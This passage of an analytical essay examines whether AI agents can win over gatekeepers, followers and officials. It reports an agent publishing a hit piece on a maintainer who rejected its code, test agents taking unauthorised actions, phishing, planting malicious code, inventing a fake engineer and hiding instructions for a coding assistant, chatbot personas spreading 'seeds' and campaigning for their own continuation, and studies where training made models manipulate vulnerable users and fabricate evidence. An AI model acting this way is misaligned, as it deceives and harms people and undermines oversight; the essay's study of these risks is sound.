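The first is Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set that task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post first. The maintainers still didn't accept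 the code, and they later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and said that the agent ran as a "social experiment" with very little guidance. The operator denied ordering or reading the post. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator steered it at 20%, and that a human wrote the post while posing as an AI at 5%. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. The agent stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them.

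The second refusal came out of a hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had left the agents connected to the internet and switched off filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public project called myNetwork. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent wrongly believed this would get it into the target system.

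Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student looking for projects to improve his CV, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent replied under its assumed name that the code was harmless, then invented a German engineer to agree with it and press the maintainer to accept the change. In Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in a sealed environment, consulted Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons.

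The agent had also tried less public routes. It sent phishing emails to the maintainer and another developer, and it hid instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant in a message on another of the maintainer's projects. The assistant might have obeyed instructions that a person would have found suspicious. A human gatekeeper who leaves the checking to software may provide little protection, although Demir also relied on an AI system to confirm that he was right.

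AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In the myNetwork case, the first warning came from a stranger who happened to be reading a public page. In the exposure formula, *n* would be the number of people who might have looked at the code, which is large for a public proposal but only 1 when an agent emails one person privately.

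### Why gatekeepers and recruits differ

Shambaugh and the maintainer of myNetwork gained nothing by saying yes. The agents weren't paying them, and bad code would have damaged software they had built or maintained for free. They could also refuse without losing anything, at least until MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh's reputation for refusing. A hired worker who refuses loses the fee, and a devoted follower may lose a relationship.

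Corporate service providers are also gatekeepers, since international standards require them to check their customers. But they depend on those customers for income, and about half of the replies in the first experiment skipped the proper check. They can be compared only loosely with the two maintainers, because writing code and selling companies are different trades and two people are too few to generalize from. Still, the comparison suggests that a person standing between an AI system and an asset is a much weaker safeguard when that person earns money only by agreeing.

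Maintainers are also harder to replace than couriers. Only matplotlib's maintainers can change matplotlib, but an agent refused by one courier can try another. A maintainer's refusal therefore protects a specific target better than it protects the public in general. The agent in the British test wanted myNetwork in particular, so one refusal was a serious obstacle. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to find scientific projects by itself, so any project that accepted its code would have been enough.

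Two refusals out of two is also weak evidence that most gatekeepers refuse. If each had only a 22% chance of refusing, both would still refuse about 5% of the time. Successes are harder to count than refusals, because a maintainer who accepts well-disguised malicious code doesn't know there is anything to report.

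## Has selection for winning people over been observed?

Shambaugh and the maintainer of myNetwork had no attachment to the agents they turned away, but in 2025 thousands of people seem to have become attached to chatbot personas. They spent hours on the personas, posted online on their behalf and tried to create more of them, mostly for no pay. Opponents of an ownership ban predict that some AI systems will last and spread because people warm to them, and these personas are the closest example outside a laboratory.

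### Spiral Personas

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, investigated what chatbots were doing with users who had lost touch with reality. She looked through hundreds of accounts by hand, possibly thousands, most of them on Reddit. Psychosis was the exception. More often, a user reported having "awakened" a chatbot, which had taken a name and claimed to be self-aware. Lopez called these chatbots Spiral Personas because their messages dwelt so much on spirals.

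Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and only a few until the start of April, when they suddenly became common. Most began with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Press accounts tend to link the rise to an update in late April, which flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it after four days, as SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* recounts. Lopez thinks that update came too late to explain the rise and suspects one from 27 March. Some users credited a feature released on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but its timing doesn't quite fit either.

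A typical user introduced the persona on Reddit by posting a long statement the persona had written. Over the following weeks, the user gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests, and the AI system wrote most of the account's comments. According to *Parasitic AI*, which Lopez wrote in 2026 for the non-profit CivAI, the user and the AI also started a project together in about 30% of cases.

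Some projects spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. Other projects produced "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it later or on another company's model. Users also set up forums and websites for "Spiralism", the vague quasi-religious outlook the personas share, and published manifestos they hoped would end up in future models' training data. Many campaigned for AI rights, especially a right to keep memories between chats.

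In one exchange, two users pasted their chatbots' messages back and forth in an encoding few people can read by eye. Lopez decoded the messages and found a publicity schedule of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two longer articles a week. The messages also listed roles for recruits, whose first task was to paste a seed into several chatbots and report what happened. Lopez found most of the personas' grander plans silly, and the schedule isn't evidence that anybody followed it.

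All three steps of selection are present here in a small way. Personas differed, some got more of their users' time than others, and users copied them. The personas gained attention and publicity, but no money. OpenAI paid for the computing, and a persona could stay online without a devoted follower until the company retired the model.

### Who is missing from the count

Lopez could see only people who chose to post. Her sample misses anyone who talked to a persona for a year and told nobody, or who tried a seed and got bored. She alone decided what counted as a case and which cases were harmful. She lists heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users.

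She later estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, a number that TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) calls uncertain. Her original post puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million. If both figures are roughly right, about one daily user in 19,000 became a public case.

At that rate of one in 19,000, a chatbot that talks to 190 million people will find thousands of followers without anyone looking for them. An agent with no users would have to approach strangers, and at $1 of computing per conversation it would pay $19,000 for one follower, which is more than five years of the $300 monthly bills that the follower is supposed to cover. The agent could do far better by going where susceptible people already gather, such as the Spiralist forums. The rate would also be higher if many cases never became public, or if a follower only had to send money and not take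 up a cause.

### Aid or parasitism

Lopez compares the harmful personas to parasites, which live off a host whether or not they intend to. A commenter on her post objected that the users may see themselves as giving "humanitarian aid" to sentient beings in danger. Anyone who believed that would naturally post strange texts to help, whereas a parasite's host doesn't choose to help it. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing how Christians behave without mentioning what they believe.

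Lopez answered that users' motives don't affect whether a persona behaves like a parasite. An ant infected with the cordyceps fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She agreed that many users act from altruism and curiosity, and that some of these relationships are odd but harmless friendships. But she thinks the personas also encouraged an inflated sense of importance in their users, which motivated much of the posting. When she tried to write that most cases weren't harmful, she found she couldn't honestly say it.

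I think Lopez is right that users' motives make no difference to selection, since a persona gets the same publicity from a kind user as from a vain one. The commenter's point matters more for whether selection favours *manipulation*. If users help because a chatbot tells them it suffers, whether that is manipulation depends largely on whether the claim is true. The personas often use the word "ache" for their loss of memory between chats, and Lopez finds it suggestive that so many use it.

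nyxwrites (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, a pseudonymous critique, points out that the reports aren't independent. The models learned from largely the same text, and their users repost one another's material. So users have little reason so far to believe the claim, and chatbots that keep making it to people who act on it are probably misleading them, whatever the chatbots' internal states.

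The commenter's account also suggests a remedy, since people who help because of a belief may stop once they lose it. Many users left after their chatbot told them a lie that was too obvious. One believed in a persona for six months, until Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from another company, challenged its claims.

### The predictions in *Persona Parasitology*

Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, asks what would follow if the comparison with parasites were more than a figure of speech. In this account, the parasite is a pattern of ideas and wording that can exist in a model or a person, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona can therefore seem kind and sincere while the pattern behind it spreads by harming people.

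How a parasite spreads affects how much it can harm its host without hurting its own spread. Similarly, a persona that depends on months of conversation with one user does better if the user stays well enough to come back. A persona that spreads through forum posts needs the user only until the posts are up, and one that spreads through training data hardly needs the user at all.

The same reasoning would apply to human intermediaries under an ownership ban. An agent whose nominee signs papers every month would benefit from keeping the nominee solvent and healthy, while an agent that hires a stranger for one errand gains nothing from the stranger's welfare. Douglas is not entirely reassured by long relationships, though, because selection there may favour personas that get as much devotion as possible while leaving the user just able to function.

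Douglas made four predictions in February 2026:

1. Within about a year, distinct variants should appear that spread by different routes and suit different kinds of people.
2. Traits that help a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, should persist, while decorative ones such as spirals should drift.
3. If AI companies suppress the personas, subtler ones that avoid detection should appear within months.
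4. Harm should split, with more very mild cases, some severe ones and fewer in between.

The prediction about variants is the easiest to check because Douglas said when to check it. If the phenomenon still has the same dynamics, imagery and followers in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

Two movements may be new variants of Spiral Personas. Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post, opened at the end of January and had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. Its agents appear to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, which Hyde (2026) describes in *Prophet bots*. *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Link, reports a movement called Robotheism, whose followers feed "sacred prompts" to chatbots and believe they have woken a god. Both have their own imagery, and Crustafarianism spreads among agents, which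 is one of the routes Douglas described. But nobody has shown that either descends from Spiral Personas, and similar models could have produced similar religions independently.

The most varied products come from companies. Pollak's *Spiralware* surveys apps that offer spiritual awakening through AI. Some speak as the user's "higher self", and others imitate a particular guru. One persona, the Architect, began in early 2025 as a free chatbot that an entrepreneur announced to his roughly 700,000 Instagram followers. Within 18 months it had become a premium feature of a streaming service, and paying pilgrims had consulted it on a phone at Stonehenge. These apps differ in what they do and whom they attract, as Douglas predicted, but people designed them to differ.

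They also make it less reassuring that a ban on AI owning assets would let firms choose which agents to keep. The firms Pollak describes already choose, and they pick whatever subscribers find spiritually compelling. He worries most about the higher-self apps, because users can dismiss a guru's advice as somebody else's opinion but may not dismiss advice from a supposedly wiser version of themselves. The ban wouldn't affect any of these businesses.

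The prediction about variants looks weak so far. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian summary of an August 2026 feature in The Verge, emphasizes how little the doctrine varied across conversations and models. But much of that material dates from 2025, and Douglas allowed that variants might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small.

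Spirals have persisted too, and a laboratory experiment suggests why. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to breed ideas that spread among AI agents. Another model rewrote a pool of prompts over successive generations, based on how well each had spread through a team of six agents assigned to write software. One agent started with the prompt and could only send messages to the others. Another agent counted as converted if its memory file clearly argued for the idea at the end. The ideas included whale welfare, the welfare of AI systems, one country's dominance over the world, and AI supremacy over humans.

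The successful prompts tended to acquire the same language of consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever the idea. If models associate this language with ideas that spread, spirals may help a pattern spread, a possibility Douglas had raised. One evolved prompt for AI welfare described an agent's memory loss as a partial death. This resembles the Spiral Personas' "ache" and fits Douglas's suggestion that patterns may spread better when their personas appear to suffer.

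Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did. Prompts bred in a team where the first agent could message everyone did poorly when they had to pass through a single go-between. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. People may be harder to protect this way, because an agent's instructions are present in every exchange, while a person has to remember the warning.

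The other two predictions are harder to check. According to Știrile ProTV, newer models are more cautious about Spiralism but not immune. A count like Lopez's would miss a persona that had evolved to escape notice. Her method also can't show how harm is distributed, because the mildest cases are the least likely to appear on Reddit.

### What users did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and within days they persuaded the company to bring the model back. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that he was getting messages asking for its return, many of them clearly written by GPT-4o itself. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes* reports a petition with 23,892 signatures and a protest outside OpenAI's offices, but cautions that a direct link with Spiralism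 is hard to establish. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it running for about six more months. This is the clearest example so far of people obtaining computing for an AI system because they were fond of it. It is a much less clear example of manipulation, because users may simply have preferred GPT-4o's style, and the messages it wrote for them may have said only what they wanted to say. Lopez first thought the campaign succeeded by luck and later became less sure. She thinks this hardly matters, because future models will learn from the record that the tactic works.

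The episode also shows the strength of a chokepoint. OpenAI could end the service whenever it chose, and in February it did, despite renewed protests. If anyone could have downloaded the model's code and weights, its followers could have kept running it themselves.

The effect of the withdrawal on the number of Spiral Personas helps to show how they spread. Suppose that *s* new personas arise in each generation without any influence from earlier ones, and that each persona leads to *R* more on average through its user's posts. If *n*ₜ is the number of new personas in generation *t*, then

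*n*ₜ₊₁ = *s* + *R* × *n*ₜ.

When *R* is below 1, the number settles at *s*/(1 − *R*). With invented values of 1,000 for *s* and 0.3 for *R*, it settles at about 1,430 per generation, 1,000 of them from the source rather than copying. If *s* then falls to zero, the next three generations have about 430, 130 and 40. If *R* were 1.2, the number would keep growing by 20% a generation even without the source.

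What happened looks like the first pattern. Posts about Spiralism fell sharply after the retirement in February, according to TechRepublic. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that new cases at scale ended with GPT-4o, and concluded that the cause was the model, not a self-spreading idea. Alternatively, *R* may have been above 1 on GPT-4o and fallen with its retirement because other models were less receptive. But SMARTmania reports that many Spiralist accounts got practically no response, so they were unlikely to spread the idea to anyone.

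If *R* was well below 1, selection among the personas can't have done much. A persona that arises by itself leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) personas, counting itself, or about 1.4 when *R* is 0.3. Pilgrim's agents changed over many rounds of copying, but most of these family lines would end with their first persona, too soon for selection to improve them.

The personas have kept followers for longer than they kept spreading. CivAI reported in March 2026 that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting on the subject since August 2025. Lopez said in August 2026 that about half were still active, though she may have been restating the earlier figure. Devoted followers can evidently keep a persona going on other models for months, and an agent with bills to pay would need nothing more from them.

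### Training for approval

If copying among users didn't make the personas so appealing, the model's training probably did. The commenter who blamed GPT-4o suggested that a model trained to get upvotes or keep people talking would learn that some users respond strongly to vaguely spiritual text, and would steer users who seemed receptive toward it. OpenAI's explanation of its flattering April 2025 update gives this idea some support, because the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

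Spiral-like behaviour seems to come partly from the text that models learn from, not only from training for approval. CivAI notes that when copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, they drift towards similar mystical themes, with no user to please. Lopez also brought out Spiral-like behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before the boom. Training for approval may still have made the behaviour much more common in GPT-4o.

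Months before the boom, an experiment had shown that training on user feedback can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the reactions of simulated users, such as people seeking support in a therapy-like chat. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

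A hypothetical example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 60% of all users give an honest answer a thumbs-up, while 90% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the rest give one to a manipulative answer.

| Strategy | Thumbs-up from the vulnerable 2% | Thumbs-up from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Manipulate everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
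| Manipulate only the vulnerable | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Manipulating every user would greatly lower the model's ratings, so training discourages it. Manipulating only vulnerable users gets slightly higher average ratings than honesty, and training on each conversation strongly rewards manipulation wherever it works. A developer who watched only the average would see a 0.6-point rise and no reason to worry.

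This result bears on ownership more directly than El and Zou's experiment with sales pitches, where a pitch that captivated one of the twenty listeners and annoyed the rest would have lost. An agent that needs someone to hold its bank account can annoy nineteen people and succeed with the twentieth, which is closer to the situation that Williams and colleagues created.

Like El and Zou's audience, though, the simulated users had nothing at stake. The trained models also learned from thousands of conversations, while an agent with one server bill to pay may have only a few dozen. It would need to have learned the skill in earlier training.

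Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation with further safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler. Douglas expects something similar when companies suppress Spiral Personas.

Since then, developers have at least shown that they can counter this pressure. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, and since May 2026 ChatGPT has used summaries of earlier conversations to detect risks that build up over time. Phonandroid mentions a comparison in which GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 were less likely than GPT-4o to reinforce users' delusions. Public criticism had made flattery a risk to OpenAI's reputation. An untethered agent has no company whose reputation would suffer, and its followers would be the least likely people to complain.

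### What a test of an ownership ban would need

None of these cases was caused by a ban on AI ownership. The law didn't let GPT-4o own anything, but this put no pressure on its personas because OpenAI paid for the servers. In the training experiments, the models sought approval because the experimenters rewarded it. The evidence supports the claim that AI systems can become more manipulative when what they get depends on people's approval. It doesn't establish whether a ban would make them depend on approval more than direct ownership would.

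Researchers could test the effect of a ban with a market like the one Pilgrim and colleagues built. One group of agents would keep their earnings and pay for their own computing. In a second group, each agent would need a sponsor who held the money and could stop paying at any time. A third group would belong to a company that renewed the agents it found useful, since a ban would presumably leave many agents in that position. After the same number of rounds of copying, the researchers would compare how often the agents in each group misled people. They would also need to measure the number of manipulative agents as well as their share.

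This would be cheap to test with simulated sponsors, but they can't get lonely or lose their savings. Real sponsors would need weeks to grow attached to an agent, and some would have to be like the people Lopez found. An ethics committee might well refuse to let researchers select agents for their influence over such people.

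## Does skill at persuading the public carry over to officials and overseers?

The users who got GPT-4o reinstated were customers, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to please them. Opponents of an ownership ban need more than this example, because they expect an AI system that has learned to win over ordinary people to also win over a tax inspector, a judge or the engineer who can switch it off. If the skill works only on the public, a ban might still lead to more fraud and more lonely people paying an AI's server bills, but it wouldn't threaten the institutions meant to keep AI in check.

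An AI's ability to persuade could carry over to new settings without its inclination to do so, or the reverse. Methods that change voters' minds may or may not work on inspectors. Training an AI to persuade in one setting may or may not lead it to press its views on people, or lie to them, in others.

### Against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence of persuasive ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI system.

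The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems beat these debaters even though the debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 7.2 |
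| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the average for AI.

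In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating after four and a half months. This fading doesn't matter if an agent needs only one signature right away, but capturing an official requires the official to keep serving the agent.

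### Volume and accuracy

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Limiting the AI systems to roughly human length and speed made them no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The AI systems' checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the number of such claims predicted persuasion well across humans and AI systems.

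Participants were bad at telling which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

An earlier and much larger study by some of the same researchers found that making models more persuasive can make them less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. The most persuasive prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence. With that prompt, 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the combinations of model, training and prompt that the researchers estimated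 to be most persuasive, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So these trials show that AI systems can persuade people by giving them a lot of plausible material, some of it wrong. The case against a ban uses the word "manipulation", which implies that lying or exploiting weaknesses works better than honest argument, and the trials don't show that.

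Skill in one kind of persuasion does not guarantee skill in another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which AI systems got participants to sign real petitions and donate money. The systems' effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour, and eight prompts designed to produce action all outperformed the best prompt for changing opinions. If success at changing the public's opinions doesn't carry over to getting the same public to sign petitions, we shouldn't assume that success with the public carries over to a licensing board.

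A general-purpose model can switch methods, though. Claude Opus 4.6 did well at changing opinions, and it also raised more money than the canvassers once the researchers gave it a prompt suited to fundraising. An agent trying to persuade officials would need to find out which method works on them, with far fewer attempts than it gets with the public.

### What an official has that a participant lacks

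Knowing more about an issue gave people only weak protection in the trials. The AI systems' advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Officials usually know more than any of the participants, and it is unclear whether the advantage would be smaller still among them.

The power to verify probably matters more. A participant had 14 minutes and a chat window, while an inspector can ask for documents, consult a specialist and decide next week. If checking a claim takes ten minutes, checking the 37 claims from one conversation takes about six hours, and few inspectors would do that. But an inspector can also require the applicant to supply the evidence, and refuse the licence until it arrives. Page limits and fixed speaking times help too, since they resemble the restriction that removed the AI systems' advantage.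 They wouldn't make an AI system harmless, because a restricted one still argued as well as a coached debater.

Officials also often know what the person in front of them wants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent makes chatbots less persuasive. The experiment used 60 British policy issues on which AI systems had previously been especially persuasive, and one group saw the chatbot's actual instructions on a card beforehand. Earlier research cited in the 2026 debater study suggests that only labelling a message as AI-written doesn't have this effect. Knowing a message's purpose appears to help people resist persuasion more than knowing its author. A helpful assistant's purpose may not be as obvious as a lobbyist's usually is.

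Training may help as well. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had first role-played the training of a language model were less likely to comply with a persuasive AI system. Their odds of complying were 0.58 times those of the control group, so if half the control group had complied, about 37% of the trained group would have. The result was only just statistically significant, and it doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

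Requiring a majority of a board to agree gives an institution little protection if the members are as easy to persuade as survey participants, but much more if they are harder to persuade. In the debater study, 48% of participants who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Suppose all five members of a board oppose a decision, an AI system talks to each of them, and each independently changes sides with a probability of 48%. A majority then changes sides 46% of the time. With a probability of 30% each, the figure is 16%, and with 10% it is under 1%. A unanimity rule gives much stronger protection, since even at 48% each, all five would change sides only 2.5% of the time. Real board members also argue with each other, which may help if one of them notices a false claim.

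Officials also have more to lose by being wrong than the participants, who risked a pound at most. An official's reasons go on file, where a superior, an auditor or a court may read them, and a bad decision can end a career. An honest inspector, like the software maintainers who turned AI agents away, gains nothing by saying yes.

Years of dealing with the same party give an official time to catch it lying, but they also give the party time to renew a persuasive effect before it fades. In the 2025 experiments, around 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If each monthly conversation added 13 points and 40% of the total remained until the next one, the shift would settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and about 9 just before it. Nobody has tested whether effects add up like this, and later conversations may well achieve less than the first.

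### Experiments on professionals

No published trial seems to have had an AI system try to persuade judges, civil servants or regulators. The closest experiments either gave professionals an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong or observed what happened when professionals questioned one.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An adviser that had been right for years could presumably mislead people more easily with one bad recommendation than an adviser that had been right ten times.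 But no patient's health depended on these readings, so the radiologists had less reason to double-check than they would at work.

Professionals seem to check AI output better when they can see the underlying evidence. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, but they caught most of these. The system also corrected itself when they asked about an error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output as it gets harder to verify. This is a bad sign for officials who regulate AI systems, since these systems are among the hardest subjects to verify independently.

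Some AI systems argue back when users challenge them. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they challenged its recommendation, it first added supporting statistics, then apologised and flattered them without changing its conclusion, and finally tried a wider range of arguments. The researchers logged the exchanges but had no comparison group whose AI system conceded its errors, so the study can't be used to measure how much difference the arguing made. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection is serious, because it isn't a fault for an AI system to stand by a reasonable recommendation.

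The evidence most favorable to a ban comes from civil servants. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments, none of which found that people trusted advice more when it came from an algorithm. In the second, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and that reminder of the harm mistakes can do may have made them unusually careful.

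In an experiment that involved no AI persuader, 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They were influenced by how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant, but law students weren't. *Judge AI* (2025) later repeated the test on GPT-4o. Thirty-one judges is a small sample, but the result is a warning against assuming that professionals are always harder to sway than amateurs.

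Most evidence about AI in courts concerns tools meant to help. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. At the median level of exposure, districts with judges in the first group resolved about 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and the study found little change in the judgments' language about gender or religion. But the judgments did contain more text that a classifier identified as AI-written, even though only about a quarter of the judges had been familiar with language models beforehand. An assistant can therefore get its wording into court rulings quickly, but this does not show that an assistant with an agenda could change judges' conclusions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on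 AI advice about bail, sentencing and parole, and concludes that the advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Many judges also have little contact with such tools. Of 112 American federal judges who answered a survey, 22.4% used AI at least weekly and over a third had never used any of the tools it listed for work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*.

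### Does training in persuasion spread?

Inclination is easier to study than ability, because researchers can retrain a model and see what else changes. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%. The model's score on an honesty test fell less, from 56% to 46%.

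Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the broad misalignment that followed narrow training varied a lot from question to question. The model's internal activity before the training partly predicted where it would go wrong. This suggests that narrow training partly brings out tendencies the model already has, so two models with the same training in persuasion could turn out quite differently.

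Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on truthful arguments about harmless topics, after removing all the deceptive examples. Then they had it talk to simulated users who doubted various claims, without asking it to persuade anyone. It tried to talk users into conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%, and into plainly harmful claims in 4%, up from none. It also argued more often for weakening human control of AI. On ordinary controversial topics, its rate of attempts hardly changed. These are rates of attempts, and a model this small may convince nobody. Artificially strengthening traits such as flattery inside the model didn't reliably produce the same effect.

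The closest parallel to an official hearing a case is a courtroom game in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). Small models played the prosecutor in historical London trials, using a fixed list of evidence. During training, they were rewarded almost entirely for how far they moved the juror, played by another model, towards conviction. When the juror started out sceptical, training raised the number of invented claims per case from about one to more than six. The models also invented claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

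By the end of training, the prosecutors facing a sceptical juror invented evidence in nearly every case, compared with 73% of cases for those facing a neutral one. Officials tend to be sceptical, so an AI system trained on repeated failures to persuade them might learn to lie to them more. But the game had no defence lawyer, who in a real court could point out that the evidence doesn't exist. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. When Wei and colleagues combined guidance on acceptable methods, honest examples and penalties for dishonesty, the models balanced persuasiveness and honesty better than with any one measure alone, though the researchers still found the trade-off hard to manage.

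So the tendency to persuade, and to do so dishonestly, seems to carry over between settings, much as training for approval taught models to manipulate vulnerable users. That supports part of the fourth link. But these experiments always used another AI system as the audience, and none measured whether the trained models got better at persuading experts.

### Two ways to reach the same official

Suppose an inspector decides whether a hosting company may keep running agents that have no identified owner. An AI system that wants a favourable decision could approach her in two ways.

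An AI that owns assets might control a firm that offers an official a well-paid consultancy once she leaves her job. An AI without assets might be the assistant she has talked to every evening for a year. It has helped with her reports and her divorce, and now it mentions that the failings of a hosting company she oversees look minor. Rules on official conduct differ between countries, but most are better at catching job offers than this kind of private influence.

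| Type of rule | Paid work from an AI-owned firm | Trusted AI system that owns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery law | Catches her if the job is a reward for the decision | Needs an exchange, and there may be none |
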